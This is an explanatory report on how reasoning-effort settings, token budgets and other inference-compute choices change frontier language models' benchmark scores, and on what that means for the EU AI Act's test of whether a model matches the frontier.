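# Reasoning effort and inference compute in deciding whether an AI model matches the frontier

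## The legal comparison and the settings it leaves open

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The rules on general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The Act's enforcement mechanisms followed on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May.

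Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are roughly products, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a tool for sorting job applications. A model is the trained component inside such a product, and one model can be used in thousands of them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different downstream products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are obvious examples. The definition applies however the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) sells the model. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

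Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under Article 53 of the Act, mainly to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. If the model is classified as one "with systemic risk", the provider has heavier duties as well. It must notify the Commission, and Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. The provider of an openly released model is exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but loses that exemption if the model is classified as having systemic risk.

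### Two routes and one definition

Article 51(1) has two routes into the class. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces the wording on the *Article 51* page of its copy of the Act. Under point (a), a model belongs in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools and methodologies, "including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

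Both routes depend on what high-impact capabilities are. Under Article 3(64), a model has them if its abilities "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Act also defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) go directly from Article 50 to Article 56 and don't change the definition in Article 3(64).

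The definition compares a candidate model with a reference model, which is the frontier model the candidate has to match. A model that meets the definition in the spring can therefore fall short by the autumn, even if it is unchanged, because someone else has released a better one. The Act also does not specify how close the match has to be or which tests to use.

A capability is "recorded" when someone runs a test, and whoever tests a current language model has to decide how long it may reason, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use. Neither Article 3(64) nor Article 51 has a rule for those choices, either for the model being assessed or for the models it is compared with. Official documents that rank below the Act, including the Code of Practice for general-purpose models and a proposal from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, are relevant to these choices but do not change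 the definition.

### The presumption from training compute

Fully comparing models before anyone knew which rules applied would be slow, and Article 51(2) offers a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

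If a model exceeds the threshold, the presumption applies, and the provider has to argue against it to avoid classification. Being below the threshold implies nothing about a model's capabilities, and the model can still be classified through either route in Article 51(1). For example, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute would belong in the class if tests showed that it matched the frontier.

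The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the Act, gives the reasons for choosing this quantity. It argues that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a classification ought to track capabilities. It acknowledges that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only after the model has reached the market. It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. The recital does not mention the practical advantage that a developer can count training operations, and even forecast them, before any customer uses the model.

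Under Recital 111, the count covers computation used in activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first phase of training on very large amounts of text, and fine-tuning is the further training that turns the result into a usable assistant. Synthetic data generation means having a model write material that the developer then uses for training. Computation used when the finished model works on a customer's problem is not counted, because it happens after deployment.

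Recital 111 calls the number an "initial threshold", to be adjusted for changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware and supplemented with benchmarks. Both thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Article 51(3) makes the Commission responsible for those changes. The examples in both provisions concern how efficiently a developer can turn hardware and computation into capability. Neither provision mentions that the same trained model might become more capable by working on a problem for longer. Slaughter and May point out that the Commission's own guidelines call training compute "an imperfect proxy".

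### Weights, tokens and configurations

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Article 3(29) of the Act describes training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", which in a language model are the weights. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of one.

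Training sets the model's weights. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, repeatedly measuring how badly it predicted each next token and adjusting the weights to make its predictions slightly better. Later phases reward the model for good answers or solved problems. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights.

Inference is the use of a model's frozen weights to produce an answer. The model generates one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs the whole calculation again for the next, so writing more tokens uses more inference compute. Many current models write out long reasoning before the answer, and developers bill these reasoning tokens as output even when they hide them from the user. A reasoning effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high and maximum, changes how long the model tends to reason but doesn't change the weights.

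By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of training text, and inference takes about two per weight for every token processed. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, all active for every token, on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the Act's threshold. Writing a 10,000-token answer would then take about 2 × 10^15 operations, and a 40,000-token answer about 8 × 10^15. Both are less than a billionth of the training compute. The longer answer may be much better, but even if the law counted its compute, the total would barely change.

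Every published test score belongs to a configuration, which is the model's weights together with everything fixed for the run. That includes the effort setting, the token budget (the most tokens the model may use on one task), the number of attempts, the available tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and the context handling, which determines how much of its earlier work the model can still access. The Act, however, regulates models. On the ordinary reading of Article 3(63), a provider that sells one set of weights at four effort settings has put one model on the market.

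People who measure models often count differently, treating each effort setting separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, counts two releases as seven models in *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Grok 4.6*, with three from Google and four from SpaceXAI. The research organisation Epoch AI also has separate entries for an older model at low and high reasoning effort. Its *Grok-3 mini* entry for low effort gives a score of 137 on Epoch AI's composite index of capabilities, and the high-effort entry gives 140.

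### One model at four settings

Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI released in August 2026, shows how much the choice of effort setting can matter. It has four settings, and two independent evaluators have published results for all of them. The index scores, token counts and costs below come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs K2-V2*, whose Intelligence Index combines results from benchmarks in coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The token counts exclude input tokens. The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) and gives the share of abstract visual puzzles the model solved on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

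| Effort setting | Index score | Output tokens per task | Of which reasoning tokens | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 10,000 | 2,000 | $0.48 | 27.6% |
| Medium | 43 | 28,000 | 14,000 | $1.50 | 61.3% |
| High | 44 | 36,000 | 19,000 | $1.86 | 65.1% |
| Extra high | 44 | 38,000 | 20,000 | $2.32 | 67.1% |

The index score rises by nine points from low to high effort, and the puzzle score more than doubles. Nearly all of the index gain occurs between low and medium effort.

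Raising Grok 4.6's effort setting from low to high added nine points, which is a lot on this index. In September SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7, and its *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new, larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards successful answers. Grok 4.7 scored 46 on the index, two points more than Grok 4.6, as TecnoAndroid's *Grok 4.7 debutta* (2026) reported. The change in effort setting therefore raised the index score more than four times as much as the new model did. Individual benchmarks changed much more between the two releases (SpaceXAI reported a rise from 20.3% to 38.0% on long terminal tasks), but the company ran Grok 4.7 mostly at extra high effort and Grok 4.6 at high, so its table mixes the effects of training and effort setting.

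Whether the effort setting changes the outcome of a comparison depends on the reference model's score. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort scored 32 in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, and Grok 4.6 beats that at every setting. A reference model above 44 would beat Grok 4.6 at every setting. Grok 4.6 would score below a reference model at 40 on low effort but above it on medium.

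The band is wide enough to matter for claims about the frontier. When Grok 4.6 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had joined the frontier with a score of 61, in line with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort and two points behind Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.6 earned that score at high effort on an earlier edition of the index, where Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 56. A loss of nine points would have left Grok 4.6 at 52, behind Gemini 3.7 Flash and well behind the leaders. The two editions use different scales, so the 52 is only an illustration, but a change of setting could easily erase a five-point lead.

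The same example shows the risk of comparing scores from different months. Grok 4.6 at high effort scored 61 in August and 44 on the later edition in the table. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* currently lists it at 31 with extra high effort. The last drop very probably reflects version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October 2026 with two new benchmarks, three replaced or revised ones and three removed. A score of 44 from September and one of 46 from November therefore don't show which model is ahead.

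Testing every model at its highest setting would not make the comparison even, because the names of the settings have no common meaning. At the top of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 has 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, both at "max", while the next developer's best entry, Gemini 4 Argon, has 50 at "high". The settings also involve different amounts of computation. TecnoAndroid, citing the index's own tabulations, reports that Grok 4.7 used about 81,000 output tokens per task at extra high effort, and GPT-6 Astra about 27,000 at maximum effort. Astra still scored higher. Giving both models the same number of tokens would be a different test from running each at its top setting, and matching them on cost would be a third, since developers charge different prices per token.

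The Act's definition therefore leaves two questions open. The first is which configurations of the candidate and reference models to compare, since one set of weights can fall on either side of the line. The second is how well training compute, the basis for the presumption in Article 51(2), still predicts the capability a test will measure if a finished model can gain this much from computation that the 10^25 threshold does not count.

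## How reasoning settings change a model's answers

Nearly every way of getting more out of a finished model makes it process more tokens. At two operations per weight for each token, generating T tokens with N active parameters (the weights that take part in calculating each token) takes about

C ≈ 2NT

floating-point operations. With 50 billion active parameters and 20,000 tokens, that comes to about 2 × 10^15 FLOP.

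The word "active" matters because many recent models use only a small part of the network to process each token, a design called mixture of experts. Reflection's Beam, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights), has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Writing 20,000 tokens with Beam therefore takes about 9 × 10^14 FLOP. Using the total parameter count in the formula would give a figure 21 times too high.

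The formula is still only a rough guide, because it leaves out the work of looking back over earlier tokens, which grows as the text gets longer, and because reading can take less computation than writing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a design that roughly halves the computation for reading a long prompt.

Training fixes N, so the settings below work mainly by changing T. A developer or user can use more tokens on one long attempt (serial scaling) or spread them over several independent attempts (parallel scaling). By the formula, one attempt of 200,000 tokens and ten attempts of 20,000 tokens use the same compute, about 2 × 10^16 FLOP for the 50-billion-parameter model, but the chance of getting a usable answer can be very different.

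### From reasoning models to reasoning settings

In 2024, OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, popular. DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe, which *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) explains. DeepSeek had the model attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check. It gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a separate reward for using the right format. It gave no reward for the reasoning text itself, but the model still learned to write out intermediate steps and to go back and correct its mistakes.

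Reasoning was a separate product at first. *The Thinking Dial*, a commentary on these products, describes how users picked o1 for a hard problem and GPT-4o for a quick reply. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could do both. It had a switch for extended reasoning, and developers could set a limit on reasoning tokens. OpenAI released GPT-5 in mid-2025 with a router that chose between quick and longer processing, and GPT-5.2 in December had five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. In February 2026 Google gave Gemini 3.1 Pro three levels, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 four.

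The table shows what some later models offer. The GPT-5.6 entry comes from Raschka, and the Claude Opus 5.5 entry comes from T-Systems' *Reasoning*, a guide to a service that resells access to other companies' models. The others come from DeepSeek's report, a developer guide by Kimi (the brand of the Chinese company Moonshot), and Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, which documents the open-weight model Inkling.

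| Model | Settings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Five or six levels for each of three model sizes; the "Ultra" level adds four subagents | Raschka |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None, minimal, low, medium, high, extra high, max | T-Systems |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Low (50), high (75), max (100) | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Kimi K3 | Low, high, max; reasoning is always on | Kimi |
| Inkling | Any number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 | Thinking Machines |

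Users often reach a model through other software, which can translate the names of effort settings. T-Systems accepts eight effort names for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, including "ultra", and five of them have no counterpart among DeepSeek's own three tiers. The software described in Pipelex's *Reasoning Controls* sends "extra high" to OpenAI's models when the user asks for "max". A test report that gives only the name of a setting may therefore not identify what the model received.

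### Training a model to follow an effort label

The effort label reaches the model as text. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, a line in the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message) gives the effort as low, medium or high. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a similar line with a number from 1 to 100. OpenAI has not published how the menu in its commercial products works, but Raschka presumes that it just changes the effort line in the system prompt.

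The same line would do little in a model that had never been trained on it. The developer has to teach the model to connect the label with a length, and the ordinary reward for correct answers does not encourage brevity. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for length from the reward and make that penalty depend on the label.

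DeepSeek has published its formula. It adds this term to the reward for each response:

r = −min{C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L_norm}, where k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here b is the effort number in the prompt, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens in the response, and L_norm is a reference length. C_max caps the deduction. The penalty weight on length, k(b), is k₀ at the lowest effort used in training and falls exponentially as effort rises. Each increase of τ in the effort number reduces this weight to about 37% of its previous value.

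As an invented example, suppose that k₀ is 0.2, the lowest effort is 50, τ is 25, L_norm is 10,000 tokens and the cap is not reached. Another 10,000 reasoning tokens then reduce the reward by 0.20 at effort 50, about 0.07 at effort 75 and about 0.03 at effort 100. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and those tokens raise the chance of one from 60% to 70%, they add 0.10 on average before the reduction. Reasoning for longer therefore raises the average reward at efforts 75 and 100 but lowers it at 50. Over many such problems, training pushes the model to stop early when the prompt contains a low effort number and to continue when it contains a high one.

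DeepSeek compares each response only with others to the same problem at the same effort level, so a long response at level 100 isn't marked down because a shorter one at level 50 received a smaller length penalty. Training uses only a few effort levels, but DeepSeek reports that the levels in between give intermediate behaviour.

Other developers use harsher penalties. If Beam exhausts the budget for its effort level during a training attempt, Reflection stops the attempt and gives it no reward for correctness. For Kimi K3, according to Raschka, a response to a simple checkable problem earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, but −1 if it exceeds its budget. Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of K3, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, and then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine.

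Developers can also teach a model what the label means by fine-tuning it on prompts paired with answers of the desired length. NVIDIA added a medium-effort mode to Nemotron 3 Ultra this way, using answers that the larger gpt-oss model had written at medium effort, and then refined the mode with reinforcement learning.

Researchers have also tried putting an exact length in the prompt. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes L1, which trains a model on instructions to think for a given number of tokens. *E1* argues that this requires the user to know in advance how hard the problem is, so it trains on a relative effort value instead. At maximum effort, the length adapts to the problem.

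After this training, Inkling tends to reason more at higher effort values, but Thinking Machines warns that a higher value doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response in any single case, and that an effort of 0.0 doesn't strictly prevent reasoning. It recommends comparing several samples or average benchmark scores.

The effort setting can also affect more than the reasoning. According to a developer's blog post, *LLM Reasoning Modes (3/6)* (2026), Claude's effort setting influences every token in the response, including tool calls. The figures for Grok 4.6 are consistent with this, as its non-reasoning output grew from 8,000 tokens per task at low effort to 17,000 at high effort.

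Developers choose how high a model's effort settings go. Reflection found that reinforcement learning extended the range of effort levels over which Beam's scores kept improving. How much a model gains from a high setting therefore depends partly on its training, and another developer's "max" may be far from the point where more reasoning stops helping.

### Limits on reasoning tokens

A token limit differs from an effort label because software outside the model enforces it. Normally the model reasons until it generates a marker that ends its reasoning. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) describes budget forcing, in which the software counts the reasoning tokens and adds the marker itself when the model reaches the limit. Some versions also insert a short phrase that prompts for an answer. The model then answers from the reasoning it has written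 so far.

The same technique can lengthen the reasoning. If the model is about to finish early, the software blocks the end marker and adds a word such as "Wait", and the model continues from there. It may find a mistake in its earlier work or repeat the same steps.

A model that was never trained on interrupted reasoning may answer badly when its reasoning is stopped early. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on reasoning texts cut at random points and paired with the original final answers, so that it learned to answer from incomplete reasoning. Qwen3, another open-weight model, had no such training, but according to Raschka, its developers found that it could also answer from incomplete reasoning after learning to answer both with and without reasoning.

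A cap on total output is cruder, because it can end a run while the model is still reasoning. The model then gives no answer, and a benchmark will normally score that as wrong. Thinking Machines points out that Inkling's effort value and its output cap are independent, so higher effort may need a higher cap. Suppose a model needs 30,000 tokens for a problem at high effort and 5,000 at low effort, and the tester allows 16,000 output tokens. The model would fail at high effort but might succeed at low effort, and the test would make the higher setting look worse than it is.

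These caps differ between tests and between products. For the earlier model K2 Thinking, Kimi allowed 96,000 reasoning tokens per problem on some benchmarks and 128,000 on others. Kimi K3 has a default output cap of 131,072 tokens, which users can raise to 1,048,576. Someone who tests K3 at maximum effort with the default cap limits it to an eighth of the output it could otherwise produce.

### When the model or a router sets the length

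Even at a fixed effort setting, a model normally determines when its reasoning ends, so it may spend 500 tokens on one question and 50,000 on the next. Anthropic made this the main way of controlling reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6. By default, the model uses "adaptive thinking", which varies its reasoning with the difficulty of the task and the context, and developers can override this with four effort levels. Evaluators using this kind of setting can't know how much inference compute a test will use until it is over, so they have to record the tokens used as well as the setting.

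Before the answer starts, a router estimates how much work the user's question needs and passes it to a quick mode, a slow mode or a different model. GPT-5's router does this for ChatGPT users, but OpenAI has not published its details.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a small router whose workings are public. They recorded how often a model answered each of 200 competition mathematics questions correctly when they sampled 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses and took the most common answer. For each question, they identified the number of responses that best balanced accuracy against compute. They then trained a small classifier to predict that number from 16 features that take little compute to obtain, such as the question's length and a language model's uncertainty on a quick first pass.

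The router allocated few responses to easy questions and to those the model had little chance of answering correctly, and more to questions where extra responses helped. With DeepSeek-V3, it reached 56.2% accuracy using an average of 1.87 responses per question, compared with 51.7% when every question got two. The model's weights were the same in both cases, and the router used slightly less computation.

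Routers complicate comparisons between models because a score from a routed product depends on the routing as well as the model's ability. If the router misclassifies a hard question as easy, the question gets too little reasoning. If the router can switch between models, the score doesn't measure any single model. The product may also change without a new release. *The Thinking Dial* reports that OpenAI has repeatedly adjusted ChatGPT's default reasoning times. Kimi warns that its chat product, which uses fewer tools and steps than its benchmark runs, may not reproduce K2 Thinking's published scores.

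### Summarising old context

A language model can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window. The user's request, the model's own reasoning and the output of its tools all count towards this limit. On a long programming task, file contents and error messages can fill even a large window.

The software running the model can work around this limit. When the context window is nearly full, it prompts the model to summarise the work so far, removes the older text and continues from the original request and the summary. Suppose the software does this whenever the context reaches 180,000 tokens, and each later round starts with 5,000 tokens of request and summary. After ten rounds, the run will have used about 1.75 million tokens, nearly ten times what the model could process at once.

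The summary inevitably loses information. If it omits that an approach has failed, the model may try that approach again, and if it contains a mistake, every later round starts from that mistake. A larger token budget therefore helps only if the model can still work productively with the context it has left. Some software deletes only old tool outputs instead of summarizing.

A model's answers can also depend on whether it keeps its earlier reasoning. The developers of GLM-5, another open-weight model, trained it to reuse reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, according to Raschka. Kimi tells developers to send K3's complete earlier messages back unchanged when a conversation continues or the model uses a tool. An evaluator whose software removes earlier reasoning to save tokens would be testing a different configuration, even with the same weights and effort setting.

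### Several attempts at once

Parallel scaling starts with the same problem and runs the model on it several times. Language models choose each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. If each has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance that all k = 10 attempts fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so pass@10 is about 0.89. Compute rises in proportion to the number of attempts, to about 2NTk FLOP.

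Using a benchmark average as p in this formula would be a mistake. A score of 20% could mean that the model has a 20% chance on every task, or a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others. In the second case, ten attempts would raise the average only to about 50%, because more attempts don't help where p is zero. Zhai and colleagues found that results on some questions in their mathematics set improved quickly with more samples, while other questions remained unsolved at every budget they tried.

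A pass@10 of 0.89 means that at least one of ten answers is correct 89% of the time, but the user still has to choose one. If nothing distinguishes the correct answer, a random choice succeeds 20% of the time, the same as a single attempt. The gain is usable only with a selector that can recognise a correct attempt.

Some tasks have a good way to select the best of several attempts. A programmer can run tests on ten versions of a function, proof-checking software can verify a formal proof, and an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked. Essays and medical diagnoses have no such check. Another model can score the attempts, but it will sometimes give the highest score to a confident wrong answer, and more attempts give it more wrong answers to choose from.

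Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer across attempts and needs no outside check. It works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer, even if most attempts are wrong. If 30% of attempts give the right number and the other 70% are spread over dozens of different numbers, majority voting will usually return the right one.

If the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right, voting makes the result worse. Suppose it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote over 11 attempts is then right only about 25% of the time, and that figure approaches zero as the number of votes grows. Pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is above 99% over the same 11 attempts, so voting usually rejects a correct answer that the model did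 produce.

Voting between two responses is no more accurate than using one. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.8% with one response per question and 51.7% with two. When two answers disagree, the vote is tied, so the second response doubled the compute without helping to choose an answer.

Commercial products can also run several copies of a model on one task. Typically, a lead copy divides the work among subagents (copies that each have their own context) and combines their results. The pass@k formula doesn't apply when the subagents work on different parts of the task. GPT-5.6's Ultra setting uses four subagents, and Raschka expects it to score about the same as the "max" setting because the subagents mainly speed up the work. A higher setting can therefore cost more because it gives a faster answer.

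### Settings that users can add

A provider decides which effort labels users can choose, what each label sends to the model, which one is the default, and whether a router handles the request first. When Moonshot launched K3, the model ran at maximum effort by default, and low and high modes were due to follow (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot also fixes the values that control randomness in K3's API and allows only one response per request.

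That last restriction does not prevent parallel scaling. A user can send the same request ten times and vote on the answers, test them or pass them to another model. Users can also write their own software to divide a task among several copies or summarise old context. The wording of a request can also change how long the model reasons. In a small test for Raindrop's *Think harder*, adding an instruction to think hard usually increased token use and asking for brief reasoning usually reduced it, even when the effort setting was explicitly set to low or maximum.

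Some controls require access to the reasoning as the model generates it. Providers of closed models usually don't let customers insert text into the reasoning or suppress the marker that ends it, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can do both. Valluri and colleagues added their markers to openly available Qwen and Gemma models by changing the software that runs them, without altering the weights.

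Open weights also let users go beyond the settings the provider offers. DeepSeek's interface offers three effort values for V4.1-Flash, but someone running the weights can put any number from 1 to 100 in the prompt, force the reasoning to continue past where the model would stop, and collect hundreds of attempts. They can also fine-tune the model to use longer reasoning better, although this changes the weights, not just the configuration.

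A provider of a closed model can withdraw a high effort setting from all its customers at once, though they may still be able to repeat requests and choose the most common answer. Once the weights are public, withdrawing the setting from the provider's own service does not make downloaded copies less capable.

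## How far scores move with inference compute

An evaluator can raise a model's inference compute by choosing a higher effort setting, or by keeping the setting fixed and letting the model use more tokens in total, and researchers have measured both. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, studied larger token budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tracked how frontier models' scores rose with budgets of millions of tokens per task.

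### How the AISI study worked

The main experiment tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on five benchmarks. All six models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The study also reuses AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which cover a partly different set of models, the latest being Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026.

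| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Complete jobs in a computer terminal | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix or extend real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Answer clinical questions | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many disciplines | 100 | 5 million |
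| Cyber CTFs | Break into a system and find a hidden "flag" | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

These budgets count input, output and reasoning tokens. Agent software usually sends the history of the work back to the model at every step, so a run of 50 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens uses 5 million tokens even if the model writes very little.

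The main experiment fixed the effort setting at high for OpenAI's models and extra high for Anthropic's, with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The results therefore show how scores change when a model can take more steps, but not when it reasons for longer before each step.

To make large budgets usable, the software summarised the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens and let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. A separate language model checked for repetition and ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row.

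McFadyen and colleagues ran the five main benchmarks under two feedback conditions. Without feedback, the model was told only that the software had saved its answer. With "oracle" feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, its partial score), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Each model attempted every task five times under each condition, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. All the cybersecurity runs included feedback on success.

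### From single runs to a curve

An inference-scaling curve shows the score a model would have had at each smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues built theirs from a step function for each run i:

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

Here s_i is the best score in the run, which on most benchmarks is 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise. κ_i is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve for a benchmark is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. Suppose a model attempts one task five times, succeeds after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and fails twice. Its curve rises to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 6 million, then stays flat.

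A curve built this way can never fall, so it can show how much extra tokens help but not whether they do harm. If a model submits the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one, the run still counts as a success. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs without feedback by their first or last answer instead, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

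To judge whether a curve was still rising when the budget ran out, the study compares the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g_cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 61.5% at 10 million has a slope of 1.5 / 0.301, or about 5. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having plateaued when its slope is below 1, which means the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points.

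That threshold is sensitive for samples of this size. With 100 tasks and five runs each, every success adds 0.2 points, so two late successes are enough to make a curve count as rising. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks, one late success is enough.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. Three of five were still improving on The Last Ones. The other two had stopped, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could get no further and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. On HealthBench, every model plateaued within 16,000 tokens.

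### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The study mainly compares its own large budgets with those typical of published evaluations. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6.3 |
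| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores were rising faster per tenfold increase in compute than scores on Humanity's Last Exam. TerminalBench looks insensitive to compute in the fourth column because its budget grew by only 37%. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench scores hardly moved at these budgets.

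The typical budgets are partly estimates. TerminalBench limits the time per task and SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of turns, so McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens their own runs had used by the point where those limits would have applied. The counts ranged from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and from 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The gains in the table start from the top of each range. The published limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench cover only output tokens, but both benchmarks consist of questions answered without tools, so there is little input to add.

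The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. It is based on only 12 problems, so each one is worth 8.3 points. The average gain of 11.7 points has a spread of ±11.0, so some models gained far more than others. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models may have seen the public FrontierMath problems in training.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it wasn't. A programmer can often get feedback like this by running tests, but someone who asks a model an expert question usually does so because they don't know the answer. The 8.3-point gain is more realistic for that use, though even this figure counts any correct answer in the run, including one the model later abandoned.

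Many failed runs stopped well before using their full budget. Without feedback, the repetition check stopped between 92% and 100% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, where 34% used all 10 million tokens. A flat curve may therefore mean that the model had stopped finding new approaches with this particular software. McFadyen and colleagues tested only one agent design, with no elaborate search or verification methods, and regard their gains as a lower bound on what better software could achieve.

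### Why AISI's later figures look larger

AISI summarised this work in a July 2026 blog post, *More compute, more capability*, which reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two benchmarks.

The figures are compatible because they start from different token budgets. The paper starts at 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, after most of the improvement has happened. The post starts at 1 million, near the bottom of both typical budget ranges. It also uses the low end of the range when it describes TerminalBench scores as still improving at ten times the usual public budget.

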